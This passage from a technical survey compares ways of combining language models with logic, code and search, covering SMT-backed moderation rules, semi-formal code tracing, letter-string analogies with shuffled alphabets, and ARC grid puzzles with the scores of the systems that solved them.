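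Smaller models often did worse with QuaSAR than with chain of thought. Qwen2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, scored 79.1% on a set of algebra questions with chain of thought and 72.6% with QuaSAR. After training on QuaSAR answers written by GPT-4o, small models beat those trained on chain-of-thought answers on most benchmarks, though Qwen2-7B still did worse on the algebra questions. QuaSAR takes one call per question, but its replies are longer than chain of thought, filling most of a page rather than a paragraph in the fog example.

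### English clauses joined by logic

*Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (Oh, Stern and colleagues, 2026) brought the solver back but gave it less to do. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines a SAT solver with specialised parts that check what its true-or-false assignments imply about numbers, strings or other matters. For example, if the SAT solver makes both "x > 3" and "x < 2" true, the arithmetic part rejects the combination. In Logitext, the paper's language, a language model acts as another specialised part that handles questions about meaning.

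Someone first marks the clauses that matter in a document and writes the logic that joins them. In simplified notation, the moderation rule could become:

```
C1 = [[the message insults someone]]
C2 = [[someone it insults is a private person]]
C3 = [[the message quotes an insult to condemn it]]
remove = C1 and C2 and not C3
```

The clauses in double brackets stay in English, and a language model judges whether each is true of a message. The Z3 solver handles the last line. Nobody has to define "private person" in advance, so the same clause can cover landlords, streamers and retired politicians.

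For the landlord post, though, all three clauses are true, so the post stays up. The author divided the rule incorrectly. C3 should be that the poster condemns *every* insult to a private person. The logic connecting the clauses is as rigid as a formula in Cyc, even though the English within each clause is flexible.

Logitext can also run a rule in reverse to write test messages. Z3 picks a combination of true and false clauses that fits the logic, the language model writes a message to match, and a second call checks it. If any clauses don't match, the model gets a list of them and rewrites the message. After a fixed number of failed rounds, Z3 rules out the combination and picks another. Three clauses have eight combinations, but three of these are impossible, because a message without insults can't insult a private person or quote an insult. Z3 can still pick them unless the author adds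 that C2 and C3 each require C1. The other five combinations take at least ten model calls, two for each message.

In one of Oh and colleagues' examples, the combination required a political reference but no party, politician, royalty or political discussion. After several attempts, the model produced a gamer's post about beating a boss beneath a "Capitol-like dome". In their example prompt, the model labelled the clause about political parties as true for one draft, then explained that no party appeared in the text. Z3 receives only the label, so it cannot detect this kind of error.

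Oh and colleagues tested classification with GPT-4o on five moderation policies, five legal tasks and five general instruction-following tasks. With 12 examples per task, Logitext beat a prompt containing a few worked examples on the moderation and general tasks but lost on the legal ones. When they reran the legal tasks with 100 examples each and the general tasks with 50, Logitext won seven of the ten. It lost the other three by wide margins, in one case 33% to 72%, so it averaged 62% over the ten tasks against the prompt's 64%. They had not yet rerun the moderation policies, where Logitext had done best.

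The losses came mainly from misjudged clauses. In some cases, the model would have reached the right answer by reading the text as a whole. Some annotations also treated a list of examples as a list of requirements. But a misjudged clause doesn't always change the result. When Oh and colleagues examined one policy with a small model, most messages had at least one misjudged clause, but many of these clauses were alternatives joined by "or", so only one of them had to be true.

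Their comparison included a system in which a language model chose how much logic to use. The model first classified the task as a simple decision, a combination of yes-or-no conditions, or a problem involving quantities and relations, and then wrote code for Z3 at that level. This system averaged 40% over the ten rerun tasks. It scored only 2% on a legal task with yes-or-no answers, where guessing should get about half right, so the code probably often failed to run. The result is stronger evidence against this implementation than against adaptive choice in general. Pan and colleagues had avoided the problem by choosing each solver themselves, but this works only if somebody knows in advance what kind of task will arrive, which is difficult when the task is atypical.

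### Tracing code without running it

Although programs have precise meanings, fully formalising a large project may require formalising several languages and frameworks. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) of Meta therefore asked a language model for a partly formal argument in English, a method they call semi-formal reasoning.

The main task was to decide whether two patches (proposed changes to a program) would pass and fail the same tests. The model could search and read the project's files but not run its code. A template required it to state what each patch changes, trace each test under each patch, and draw a conclusion from the definition of equivalence. If it answered "not equivalent", it had to name a test with different outcomes.

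In one pair, from the web framework Django, both patches were meant to print the last two digits of a year. One used `format(year, "04d")[-2:]`, and the other took the remainder after dividing by 100. Without the template, the model treated `format` as Python's built-in function and concluded that the patches were equivalent. With the template, it looked up the definition and found that the file had its own `format`, which expects a date and crashes when given a number.

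Ugare and Chandra tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models could explore the files in both score columns of the table below. One step is roughly one model call.

| Task | Model | Free reasoning | With template | Average steps |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 170 difficult pairs of patches | Opus | 78.2% | 88.8% | 10.1 → 28.2 |
| 200 randomly chosen patches | Opus | 87.0% | 93.0% | 19.7 → 37.8 |
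| 200 randomly chosen patches | Sonnet | 84.5% | 91.5% | 20.7 → 43.2 |
| 15 questions about code | Opus | 78.3% | 87.0% | 10.8 → 19.7 |
| 15 questions about code | Sonnet | 84.2% | 84.8% | 17.6 → 25.3 |
| Finding all faulty code in 90 bugs, in five guesses | Opus | 43.3% | 47.8% | – |
| Finding all faulty code in 90 bugs, in five guesses | Sonnet | 31.1% | 30.0% | – |

On the random patches, a single call to Opus without exploration got 86% right. Free exploration took about 20 steps and added one percentage point, and the template took 18 more steps and added another six points. On the difficult pairs, the template nearly halved the errors but took 2.8 times as many steps. The gains on questions about code are less certain because there were only 15 questions, so each one changes the score by almost 7 points.

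Ugare and Chandra's own error analysis contradicts their description of the completed template as a certificate and their claim that the agent "cannot skip cases or make unsupported claims". Opus sometimes assumed what a function did without tracing it, guessed the behaviour of outside libraries from their names, or dismissed a real difference as irrelevant. In one answer, it traced five functions carefully but overlooked later code that already handled the problem. The template makes such gaps easier for a reader to find, but no program rejects an incomplete template.

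Running the tests would answer the question, and Ugare and Chandra used test results to score the answers. Their method is useful where running code takes too much computation or setup, for example when training a model on huge numbers of patches. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) favours execution because the software surrounding a model can run code and inspect the results, but has little ability to verify the intermediate states of purely textual reasoning.

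### One post at three levels

The same kind of template could help with the landlord post. A line beginning "For each insult:" would prompt the model to consider "cow" and "pig" separately, which the three-clause version did not do. The line would still only be a request in the prompt, and no program would enforce it.

| Level | What stays in English | What a program can check | Model calls for one post |
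|---|---|---|---|
| Full translation | Nothing | That the formulas are valid and the verdict follows from them | One, plus any repairs |
| Clauses joined by logic | The meaning of each clause | That the verdict follows from the judgements, and which combinations the rule allows | One for all three clauses, or one each |
| Structured prose | Most of the argument | Only that the required headings are there | One, or dozens if the model looks things up |

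At every level of formalisation, a language model decides whether the landlord is a private person. Full translation takes few model calls when it works, but the model has to express everything in a form the solver accepts. Structured prose adapts most easily to an unfamiliar case because nobody has to choose predicates or clauses in advance. However, it offers the least protection against mistakes.

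### Do stronger models still gain?

Oh and colleagues compared language models applying a whole moderation policy with the same models judging only its clauses while a solver combined the judgements. For classifying messages, using the solver helped less as the models became stronger. A strong model can apply the "and", "or" and "not" in a short rule without a solver.

The solver, Z3, was still much better than GPT-5 at listing every valid combination of clauses. GPT-5 missed more than 99% of the combinations that Z3 found, mostly because there were so many. A policy with 22 clauses has about four million possible combinations, so a model could list thousands of valid ones and still miss 99%. GPT-5 could presumably write a short program to list them, but then symbolic code would again be doing the enumeration.

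With Ugare and Chandra's template, Opus improved on all three tasks. Sonnet gained 7 points on the patches and almost nothing on the questions, and lost about a point when looking for faults. Ugare and Chandra suggest that the benefit may level off once a model is already good at a task. That could explain Sonnet's result on the questions, where it started ahead of Opus, but not its result on the faults, where it started far behind.

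GPT-5 and the two Claude models date from 2025 and newer models have overtaken them, so these results don't establish whether the strongest models of 2026 still benefit from templates. That depends partly on how often coding agents already trace a program's behaviour before acting. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) uses Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, to detect such reasoning in agents' records. A majority of three human reviewers agreed with the model's judgement on 59 of 60 records where it found such reasoning and 53 of 60 where it didn't.

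### Drexler's graphs of vectors

All these methods leave the unformalised part in English. Drexler (2021), in *Language for Intelligent Machines*, proposed that machines instead use quasilinguistic neural representations (QNRs). A QNR is a graph of linked nodes that hold learned vectors instead of words. For the landlord post, a node for the insult "pig" might link to one for the poster and one for the landlord. The landlord's vector could place him closer to a neighbour than to a senator, without labelling him private or public. Machines would read and write large shared stores of these graphs and search them by similarity.

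Drexler argues that QNRs can be strictly more expressive than natural language. A vector can represent any word, but also a particular face that no phrase fully describes. A graph can represent the grammar of any sentence, as well as structures that no sentence has. The argument is sound, but it covers only what QNRs can represent. A digital photograph can also represent any written page and much else, yet that doesn't make photographs a better language for reasoning. Drexler acknowledges that a claim about performance in practice needs a much longer argument, which he attempts in a 175-page report, *QNRs*.

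Drexler also claims that they would be easier to compute with than natural language. Training can move a vector slightly from "private" towards "public", which it can't do to a word. Computers can also search large collections of vectors quickly. He cites a shopping site that searches about a billion items in a space of 160 dimensions.

Brachman and Levesque's work on Cyc-era languages suggests that greater expressiveness usually makes exact inference harder, and even finding one graph inside another is NP-hard in general. Drexler's proposal relies on approximate matching, which can be fast but doesn't guarantee that a conclusion follows. His representations may be easier than English to learn and search, but that doesn't make them easier to use in proofs.

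A reader of *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*, Drexler's later post on the idea, asked for a brief mathematical definition because they couldn't see how a grammar of vectors would generalise both logic and language. Another objection is that a capable system must store complicated, hard-to-interpret knowledge somewhere. If designers force it to use simple graphs, training may move the complexity into the vectors or the network that reads them. Drexler replies that opaque networks would still handle skills such as fluent conversation, while the graphs would hold knowledge that many systems could share and correct. The meaning of a vector may also drift as training continues, so older entries in a shared store could become misleading.

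Whether anything like a QNR exists depends on how much of the proposal is counted. Drexler wrote in 2021 that no sharp line separates QNRs from existing combinations of vectors and graphs, and that they were "arguably" already in use. His larger idea was an internet-scale store that machines would read, correct and extend together. A reviewer who had read the full report wrote that the proposal would guide AI towards more comprehensible systems "if implemented".

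## Letter puzzles with altered alphabets

Letter-string analogies require little knowledge beyond the order of the alphabet, whereas judging a moderation rule or a patch takes knowledge of the world or of code. The analogies therefore test how flexibly a system forms abstractions without also testing what it knows. In a typical puzzle, abc becomes abd, and the solver must say what ijk becomes. Most people answer ijl, because they describe the change as "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". The rule "replace the last letter with d" fits the example equally well and gives ijd, but people tend to agree that it is a worse abstraction.

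### Copycat's slipping concepts

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed these puzzles in the 1980s, and he and his doctoral student Melanie Mitchell wrote a program called Copycat to solve them. Copycat stores concepts such as "successor", "last", "letter" and "group" as nodes in a network. The distance between two nodes determines how easily one concept can replace the other, and these distances change while the program works on a puzzle.

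Suppose abc becomes abd and the target is iijjkk. Changing only the last letter gives iijjkl, which looks wrong to most people. In Copycat, small procedures called codelets inspect the strings and record what they find, for example that two neighbouring letters are the same. Such findings activate the concept "group", which makes other codelets more likely to look for groups. Once the program has divided the string into ii, jj and kk, it can replace "letter" with "group" in the rule, so that the rule changes the last group and gives iijjll.

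The target xyz poses a different problem for Copycat because z has no successor in its alphabet. The rule fails, and the program starts to break up the structures it has built. It may then find that a is the first letter of the alphabet and z the last. This activates the concept "opposite", which lets "last" slip to "first" and "successor" to "predecessor", and the answer becomes wyz.

There are 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> ways to cut a string of *n* letters into neighbouring groups, which makes 32 for iijjkk and 2,048 for a string twice as long. Copycat explores only some of them. It starts many readings with quick checks and spends more steps on the promising ones, a strategy called a parallel terraced scan. Its choices are nearly random while the structures fit together badly and become more predictable as the fit improves. A run typically takes hundreds or thousands of codelets, which is very little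 computation today. But two runs can end in different answers, and neither is guaranteed to be the best.

Copycat's concepts are more flexible than Cyc's because no definition specifies when a group may stand in for a letter. But Copycat's vocabulary is just as hand-made, and someone would have to rewire the successor links for a different alphabet. Its rules could describe only single-letter changes, so a puzzle about sorting letters would have needed new code.

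### GPT-3 against students

The designers of a language model don't give it such a vocabulary. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave GPT-3 letter puzzles with six kinds of change: extending a sequence, replacing the last letter with its successor, replacing the first with its predecessor, removing a repeated letter, correcting a letter that is out of sequence, and sorting the letters. In harder versions, the target also differed from the example, for instance by having doubled letters or running backwards.

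GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Its odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times theirs, so on a problem that a student had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-3 would have about a 64% chance. It also did well when the target was a series of words such as "cold cool warm", where the expected answer is "cold cool hot". Webb and colleagues concluded that such models may already have acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

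Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that web pages discuss these puzzles, so GPT-3 may have met similar ones in training. They therefore shuffled the alphabet:

| Positions | Letters in the new order |
|---|---|
| 1 to 13 | x y l k w b f z t n j r q |
| 14 to 26 | a h v g m u o p d i c s e |

Suppose b f z t becomes b f z n. What does p d i c become? Only the last letter changes, from t to n, which comes directly after t in the new order. The letter after c in that order is s, so the answer is p d i s. Someone who slipped back into the ordinary alphabet would replace c with d and answer p d i d.

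Replacing each letter with its position in the altered alphabet leads to the same answer. Counting from 1, b f z t is 6 7 8 9 and n is 10, so the last number goes up by one. The target is 21 22 23 24, which becomes 21 22 23 25, and the 25th letter is s.

Hodel and West made the puzzles harder by also using steps of two letters. For example, q a h v becomes q a h m, skipping g, and k w b f becomes k w b t, skipping z. GPT-3 got less than 10% right on four of the six kinds of puzzle, with 50 puzzles of each kind. It maintained its accuracy only on sorting and on removing a repeated letter, the two kinds that never require a new letter. The 121 students tested at the University of Washington still did well.

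### How far the models fell behind

Mitchell returned to the puzzles with Martha Lewis. In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024), they moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with other symbols. They gave the puzzles to 136 people and three OpenAI models. In their fuller study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024), they recruited 263 people and added targets that differed from the example in up to three further ways. The table gives average accuracy over ordinary and altered alphabets.

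| Further differences in the target | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| One | 35.8% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| Two | 31.7% | 19.4% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
| Three | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |

On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse as the alphabet became stranger and even worse with symbols. The models solved about 60% with the ordinary alphabet, according to *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026).

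The contrast is much weaker on harder puzzles. With three further differences, people and models did about equally badly whatever the alphabet. People also struggled when a symbol alphabet came with even one further difference. (GPT-3's figure in that row leaves out the symbol alphabets, so it looks closer to people than it should.) The case that people are more flexible therefore rests mainly on the easy puzzles. The comparison also depends on which people were tested. Lewis and Mitchell's participants, recruited online, did better than the Los Angeles students on the simplest puzzles with the ordinary alphabet, so GPT-3's original lead over people disappeared even without altered alphabets.

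### GPT-4 with code

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, and that language models count badly. They tested a newer version of GPT-4 on puzzles that used Hodel and West's alphabet, with steps of one or two letters. Without help, it got 21.7% right. It did better when it wrote out its reasoning in words, but still significantly worse than people. When it could write and run Python code, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of 196 people, who had each attempted six puzzles. When Webb and colleagues told the same system not to run code, it got 22.5% right.

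Without being told to use positions, GPT-4 wrote code that looked up each letter's position, found v and m at 15 and 17 (Python counts from 0), and applied the same step of two to f. Memorised answers can't explain this, since the system did about as well on a second shuffled alphabet that Webb and colleagues had just made up.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu's 2024 preprint of the reply lists the errors by kind of puzzle, with 20 puzzles of each kind:

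| Kind of puzzle | Correct with code | Errors that followed another valid rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| Successor | 19 | 0 of 1 |
| Remove repeated letter | 18 | 1 of 2 |
| Predecessor | 16 | 0 of 4 |
| Extend sequence | 11 | 0 of 9 |
| Sort | 6 | 6 of 14 |
| Correct a sequence | 0 | 16 of 20 |

The total is 70 out of 120, or 58%, but results differ between puzzles that become simple arithmetic once the letters are numbers and puzzles that don't. The zero for correcting a sequence is partly a result of the scoring. In Lewis and Mitchell's example with the ordinary alphabet, b f g h i becomes e f g h i, and the target is h i r k l. The expected answer is h i j k l, which repairs the sequence. "Replace the first letter with e" also fits the example and gives e i r k l, but this counts as an error. Counting all such answers as correct would raise GPT-4's total to 78%. This kind of error also accounted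 for 39% of people's wrong answers that Lewis and Mitchell examined.

### Was counting the problem?

Lewis and Mitchell deny that the puzzles require counting. To get from c to s, a solver only has to identify the next letter in the new order, and GPT-4 seemed able to do this. When asked directly for the letter before or after another in a shuffled alphabet, it was right at least 97% of the time on average. Yet Webb and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly named the interval between two letters only 10.8% of the time, which is worse than random guessing would have done, since all the intervals lay between −2 and 2.

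These results are compatible, although the two teams used different versions of GPT-4. Lewis and Mitchell gave GPT-4 a relation and asked for a letter, whereas Webb and colleagues gave it two letters and asked for the relation. An analogy requires the solver to do both, first working out from t and n that the relation is "next" and then finding the letter that comes after c. GPT-4 seems to have failed mainly at the first step, and recognising a relation in unfamiliar material is a large part of what "abstraction" means here. "Counting" is therefore too narrow a name for the weakness, at least when the letters are one position apart.

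Besides counting, the code converted an unfamiliar order of letters into ordinary numbers, and GPT-4's training data contained many number sequences. Webb and colleagues reply that people also solve new problems by mapping them onto familiar ones. That is a fair point about the combined system, which chose a useful representation without help, but it doesn't refute Lewis and Mitchell's finding about the network alone.

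GPT-4 also had to identify when it needed code. It failed nine of the ten puzzles that extended a sequence by a step of two. In those nine, it assumed a step of one and never ran code to check the interval.

Another of Lewis and Mitchell's experiments is harder to explain by counting. Webb and colleagues had invented puzzles in which a solver fills in the missing bottom-right cell of a three-by-three grid of digits. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the gap to a random cell, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people scored 71.5% on the original puzzles and 77.1% on the altered ones. GPT-4 could locate the gap in all nine positions of a simple grid. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected its accuracy (79.2%). Its ability apparently depended more on the usual layout than on the usual characters.

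Running code made answers longer. In the preprint's worked example, GPT-4 writes about a page of explanation and runs two short programs to produce four letters, which the unaided model had to give immediately. Webb and colleagues measured how much code improved accuracy, but not how much extra computation it required.

### Other changed rules

Letter puzzles are one case of a broader test that Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues introduced in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). The test keeps the general procedure of a task but changes the conditions that models would have been trained on. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9, though the method of carrying is the same. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and Google's PaLM-2 on tasks that included deduction, writing code and drawing. On most tasks the models beat random guessing under the changed conditions, which suggests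 some general skill. They still did worse than under the usual conditions, so part of their ability depended on those conditions.

All these results come from models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released by early 2024. Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left out models trained to reason at length before they answer, and such training might help with the step that GPT-4 missed. We therefore can't assume that the accuracies above apply to the models of 2026. A tester can always draw a new alphabet, since 26 letters have about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> possible orders. But the idea of shuffling the alphabet is now public and may have become familiar to newer models, so a new kind of change would test flexibility better than another shuffle.

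### Do networks make symbols unnecessary?

Webb also co-wrote a broader paper, *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025). It argues that neural networks now have abilities that researchers long took as evidence that human thought works with symbols.

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs". A system that combines symbols by rule has this property automatically, but Fodor and Pylyshyn held that the neural networks of the time did not. Today's language models rarely handle one such sentence but fail on the other. They also produce new grammatical structures. About 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a 2019 model, had a structure not found in its training data.

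People also learn rules from very few examples, because they favour some rules over others that fit equally well. For example, they favour the rule that gives ijl over the one that gives ijd. Networks can acquire such preferences through meta-learning, in which they train on many small tasks, each with its own examples and test. Memorising one rule isn't enough to solve all the tasks, so the network learns how to infer a new rule from each task's examples.

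Griffiths and colleagues conclude that this behaviour no longer shows that minds work by processing symbols. Logic and grammar may still describe the problems a mind has to solve, while something more like a neural network describes how it solves them.

The most serious objection is that a network might behave this way because training has built a symbolic system inside it. Researchers have found parts of language models that copy an item from one place to another largely regardless of what the item is, much as a program handles a variable, and some call this a form of symbol processing. If that explains the behaviour, the success of networks is evidence for symbols rather than against them. Griffiths and colleagues accept this possibility. It doesn't undermine their narrower claim that behaviour alone can't settle the matter and that defenders of symbols need new kinds of evidence, for instance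 from inside the networks.

The argument gives AI designers little reason to abandon symbols. Griffiths and colleagues point out that networks show these abilities only after training on material that symbolic systems produced, including language, mathematics and computer code. The networks also need trillions of words, whereas a person learns a language from an estimated 10 million to 100 million, and models trained on that few are much less impressive. A network can thus become flexible without hand-written rules, but computation during training replaces much of the work of writing them.

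The match with human behaviour is also incomplete. Griffiths and colleagues credit language models with human-level analogical reasoning, but the unaided GPT models didn't show it on simple puzzles with altered alphabets. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in the input, such as capital letters or misspellings, can still change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. Meta-learning could probably remove the weakness with alphabets, because a network trained on thousands of different orders would have to learn to read the order from the prompt. A shuffled alphabet would then no longer be atypical for it, but a grid with its gap in an unusual place still might be.

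## ARC grid puzzles: solutions as code, as English, or as direct answers

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, wanted a test in which each puzzle had a new rule, rather than a familiar kind of puzzle with one condition changed, such as a shuffled alphabet. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its experience and built-in knowledge into skill at unfamiliar tasks. On this view, a program that beats everyone at chess may have little intelligence if its skill comes from millions of practice games.

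Chollet released the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with that paper. Its puzzles consist of coloured grids and assume only basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count, so that people and machines start on roughly equal terms. Melanie Mitchell reports in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that Chollet designed 1,000 of them by hand. Each puzzle, or task, shows two to five pairs of grids, according to *ARCLE* (2024). Each pair has an input and the output that a hidden rule makes from it. The solver then gets another input and must produce its output cell by cell.

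### Three grey bars

Here is an invented and unusually small task, with 0 for black, 5 for grey and 2 for red:

```
Example 1                      Example 2
5 0 0 0 0      2 0 0 0 0       0 0 5 0 0      0 0 2 0 0
5 0 0 0 5  ->  2 0 0 0 5       5 0 5 0 0  ->  5 0 2 0 0
5 0 5 0 5      2 0 5 0 5       5 0 5 0 5      5 0 2 0 5

Test
0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 5
5 0 0 0 5  ->  ?
5 0 5 0 5
```

Most people would see three bars in each grid and conclude that the tallest one turns red. In the test, that is the bar on the right. The rule "paint the leftmost bar" fits the first example but not the second. The rule "paint the bar that touches the top edge" fits both examples, but no bar in the test touches the top edge, so it would change nothing.

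Earlier visual reasoning tests came with huge training sets of the same kinds of puzzle, so developers could design a system for them in advance. In ARC, the kinds of task in the training and test sets do not overlap, as *A Review of Emerging Research Directions in Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2022) explains. A network that has learned to recolour the tallest bar might have to sort bars by height or ignore bars altogether. The rules are deliberately unusual, but the format has become familiar. Researchers often use a program called Re-ARC to generate variations of the published tasks for training, according to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026).

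### Trying every program

One way to hold the rule about the bars is as a program in a small language made for such grids. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) uses an existing language with 160 functions. With some details left out, the rule takes three steps:

```
shapes  = objects(grid)
tallest = argmax(shapes, height)
output  = fill(grid, red, tallest)
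```

The first line finds the separate shapes, the second picks the one with the greatest height, and the third paints it red.

A blind search lists every possible program, runs each on the examples and keeps those that reproduce all the outputs. With 50 operations to choose from at each step, the number of five-step programs is

$$50^5 = 312{,}500{,}000$$

A computer that tested 100,000 programs a second would finish in 52 minutes. With all 160 functions, there are about 105 billion five-step programs, which would take 12 days to test. Ten-step programs built from only 50 functions would take about 31,000 years. These figures ignore the choice of colours and other inputs, which adds possibilities. They also ignore the language's type rules, which remove some by forbidding nonsense such as the height of a colour.

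An extra operation adds much less work than an extra step. A 51st operation raises the number of five-step programs by 10%, to 345 million, whereas a sixth step multiplies the number of programs by 50. If the new operation replaces two old ones, a five-step solution shrinks to four steps, and there are only 6.8 million four-step programs to try. A well-chosen abstraction, such as a single function for "the tallest shape", can therefore make a search about 46 times shorter. But designers have to guess which abstractions will be useful, and Chollet chose the test tasks to defeat such guesses.

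The language comes with 400 human-written programs, one for each training task. These show that the language can express the rule behind every training task, but not that a blind search could find the programs in a reasonable time.

### Python from a language model

A language model can narrow the search by writing only programs that look plausible. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt described such a system on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 Python programs for each task, and the system chose among them by running them on the examples. With further refinements, it solved 50% of a public test set. Eight thousand programs is far fewer than 312.5 million, and Python can express rules that no list of 50 operations covers.

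Later that year Jeremy Berman, a software entrepreneur, added a form of evolution. As he explained in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, he had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a batch of Python functions, then put the ones that did best on the examples into the prompts for the next batch. The system scored 53.6% on unpublished tasks. The same model answering on its own scored 14%, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests.

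The model was the same in both cases, so the difference of almost 40 points comes from the system around it. That system also gave the model many more attempts, so Python alone doesn't explain the difference. But more attempts help only if something can pick out the good ones, and Python makes this easy because a program gives the same output every time and takes a fraction of a second to run on three small grids.

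Passing the examples still doesn't guarantee a correct answer. A Python function that paints the bar touching the top edge would pass both examples in the task above but fail the test.

### From Python to English

In *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines*, Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues (2021) had people explain the rules of ARC tasks to each other in words alone, and collected successful instructions for 88% of the tasks. These instructions, which they call natural programs, differed from computer programs in two ways. People used a much wider range of basic concepts, and often wrote things that helped the reader understand but that no computer could execute directly.

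For the task with the bars, somebody might write: "It's a bar chart. Paint the winner red. If two bars are red, you've misunderstood." The language with 160 functions has no "bar chart" or "winner". A human reader can use the last sentence to notice a mistake, even though it isn't a step in the solution. But 12% of the tasks had no successful instructions, so English doesn't make every rule easy to convey.

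In 2025 Berman replaced Python with English in his system. By then ARC Prize had released ARC-AGI-2, a harder set whose tasks take more steps of reasoning, and the original set was now called ARC-AGI-1. Berman explains in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* that the rules behind the new tasks were often too complex to express neatly in Python and led to "unwieldy, brittle code".

His new system used xAI's Grok-4 and worked in up to three rounds:

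1. The model writes 30 sets of instructions in English. Other copies of the model follow each set on the example inputs, and the system scores the results by how many examples, or how many cells, come out right.
2. If no set is perfect, the model revises each of the best five after seeing where its outputs went wrong.
3. If there is still no perfect set, the model reads the best five together and writes five new ones.

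That makes at most 40 sets of instructions from 36 prompts. Scoring them takes more computation than writing them. With three examples per task, a model has to follow instructions up to 120 times, whereas scoring 40 Python functions would need no model calls.

A low score is also harder to interpret when solutions are written in English. A wrong output from a Python function means the function is wrong, but with English instructions, the model may instead have misapplied good ones. Berman has over 100,000 records of models writing obviously false instructions. A model might think for 20 minutes, then declare a lopsided shape symmetrical and fail to see the error when corrected. He suspects that such models learn logic separately for mathematics, code and other subjects, so their logic fails on unfamiliar material.

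The system scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 at $8.42 per task. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored 29.4%, beating the previous record of 25%, but Berman gives no cost for that result. Neither score establishes that English is better than Python, because Berman changed the model as well as the language. In the same month, a rival system that evolved programs scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1 for less money, as Kellogg (2025) noted in *Bluesky Thread*. On a set of 100 tasks, the 2.5-point gap is two or three tasks. A fair comparison would have one model evolve solutions in both Python and English, on the same tasks and with the same budget.

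### Answers without a written rule

A network can also predict the output grid directly, without writing a program or instructions. Researchers call this transduction, and call writing a rule and then applying it induction. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024) compared the two under unusually similar conditions. Li, Hu and colleagues trained some networks to write programs and others to predict outputs, using the same type of network and the same training problems, which they had generated from Python programs for ARC tasks.

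The network that wrote programs did better on tasks that needed exact calculation or combined several concepts in one rule, while the network that predicted answers directly did better when a concept was perceptual and hard to define. For example, "move each shape right by as many cells as it has holes" requires counting, which a program does exactly. "Remove the specks of noise" depends on what looks like noise, and a programmer would have to choose a size limit that might fail on the next grid.

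Li and colleagues came close to human performance on ARC by using both approaches. A simple way to combine them is to use a program when it reproduces every example and the direct prediction otherwise. The technical report *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) found the same pattern in the competition, where the best entries that used only one approach solved about 40% of the tasks and all the top scores came from combinations.

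The division became less clear in December 2024, when ARC Prize tested o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. Such a model outputs a grid, as a direct-answer system does, but in its hidden reasoning it may state a rule in English, try it on the examples and discard it. A high score for a reasoning model is therefore weak evidence that a network can solve these puzzles without an explicit rule.

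An early version of o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1. With about 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5% and produced 57 million tokens (units of text) per task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* puts the cost of the larger run at $4,560 per task. OpenAI had trained this version on three-quarters of the public training set, so it had already seen the format.

Berman calculated that his English-based system was 25 times cheaper than the smaller o3 run, which he put at $200 per task. ARC Prize has since repriced that run at $26 per task because OpenAI charged less per token for its later models. At that price, Berman's system is about three times cheaper. The computation in the o3 run hadn't changed, so cost per task depends on what companies charge as well as how much computation a model uses.

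### ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 and 2026

The best systems went from solving about a quarter of ARC-AGI-2 tasks to solving almost all of them in little more than a year.

| Date | System | Form of the solution | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Model's own answer | 5.9% | $0.49 |
| September 2025 | Berman's system with Grok-4 | Evolved English | 29.4% | – |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Model's own answer | 37.6% | $2.20 |
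| Late 2025 | Poetiq's system with Gemini 3 Pro | Repeated refinement | 54% | $30 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Model's own answer | 90.4% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | Model's own answer | 95.0% | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | Model's own answer | 95.8% | – |

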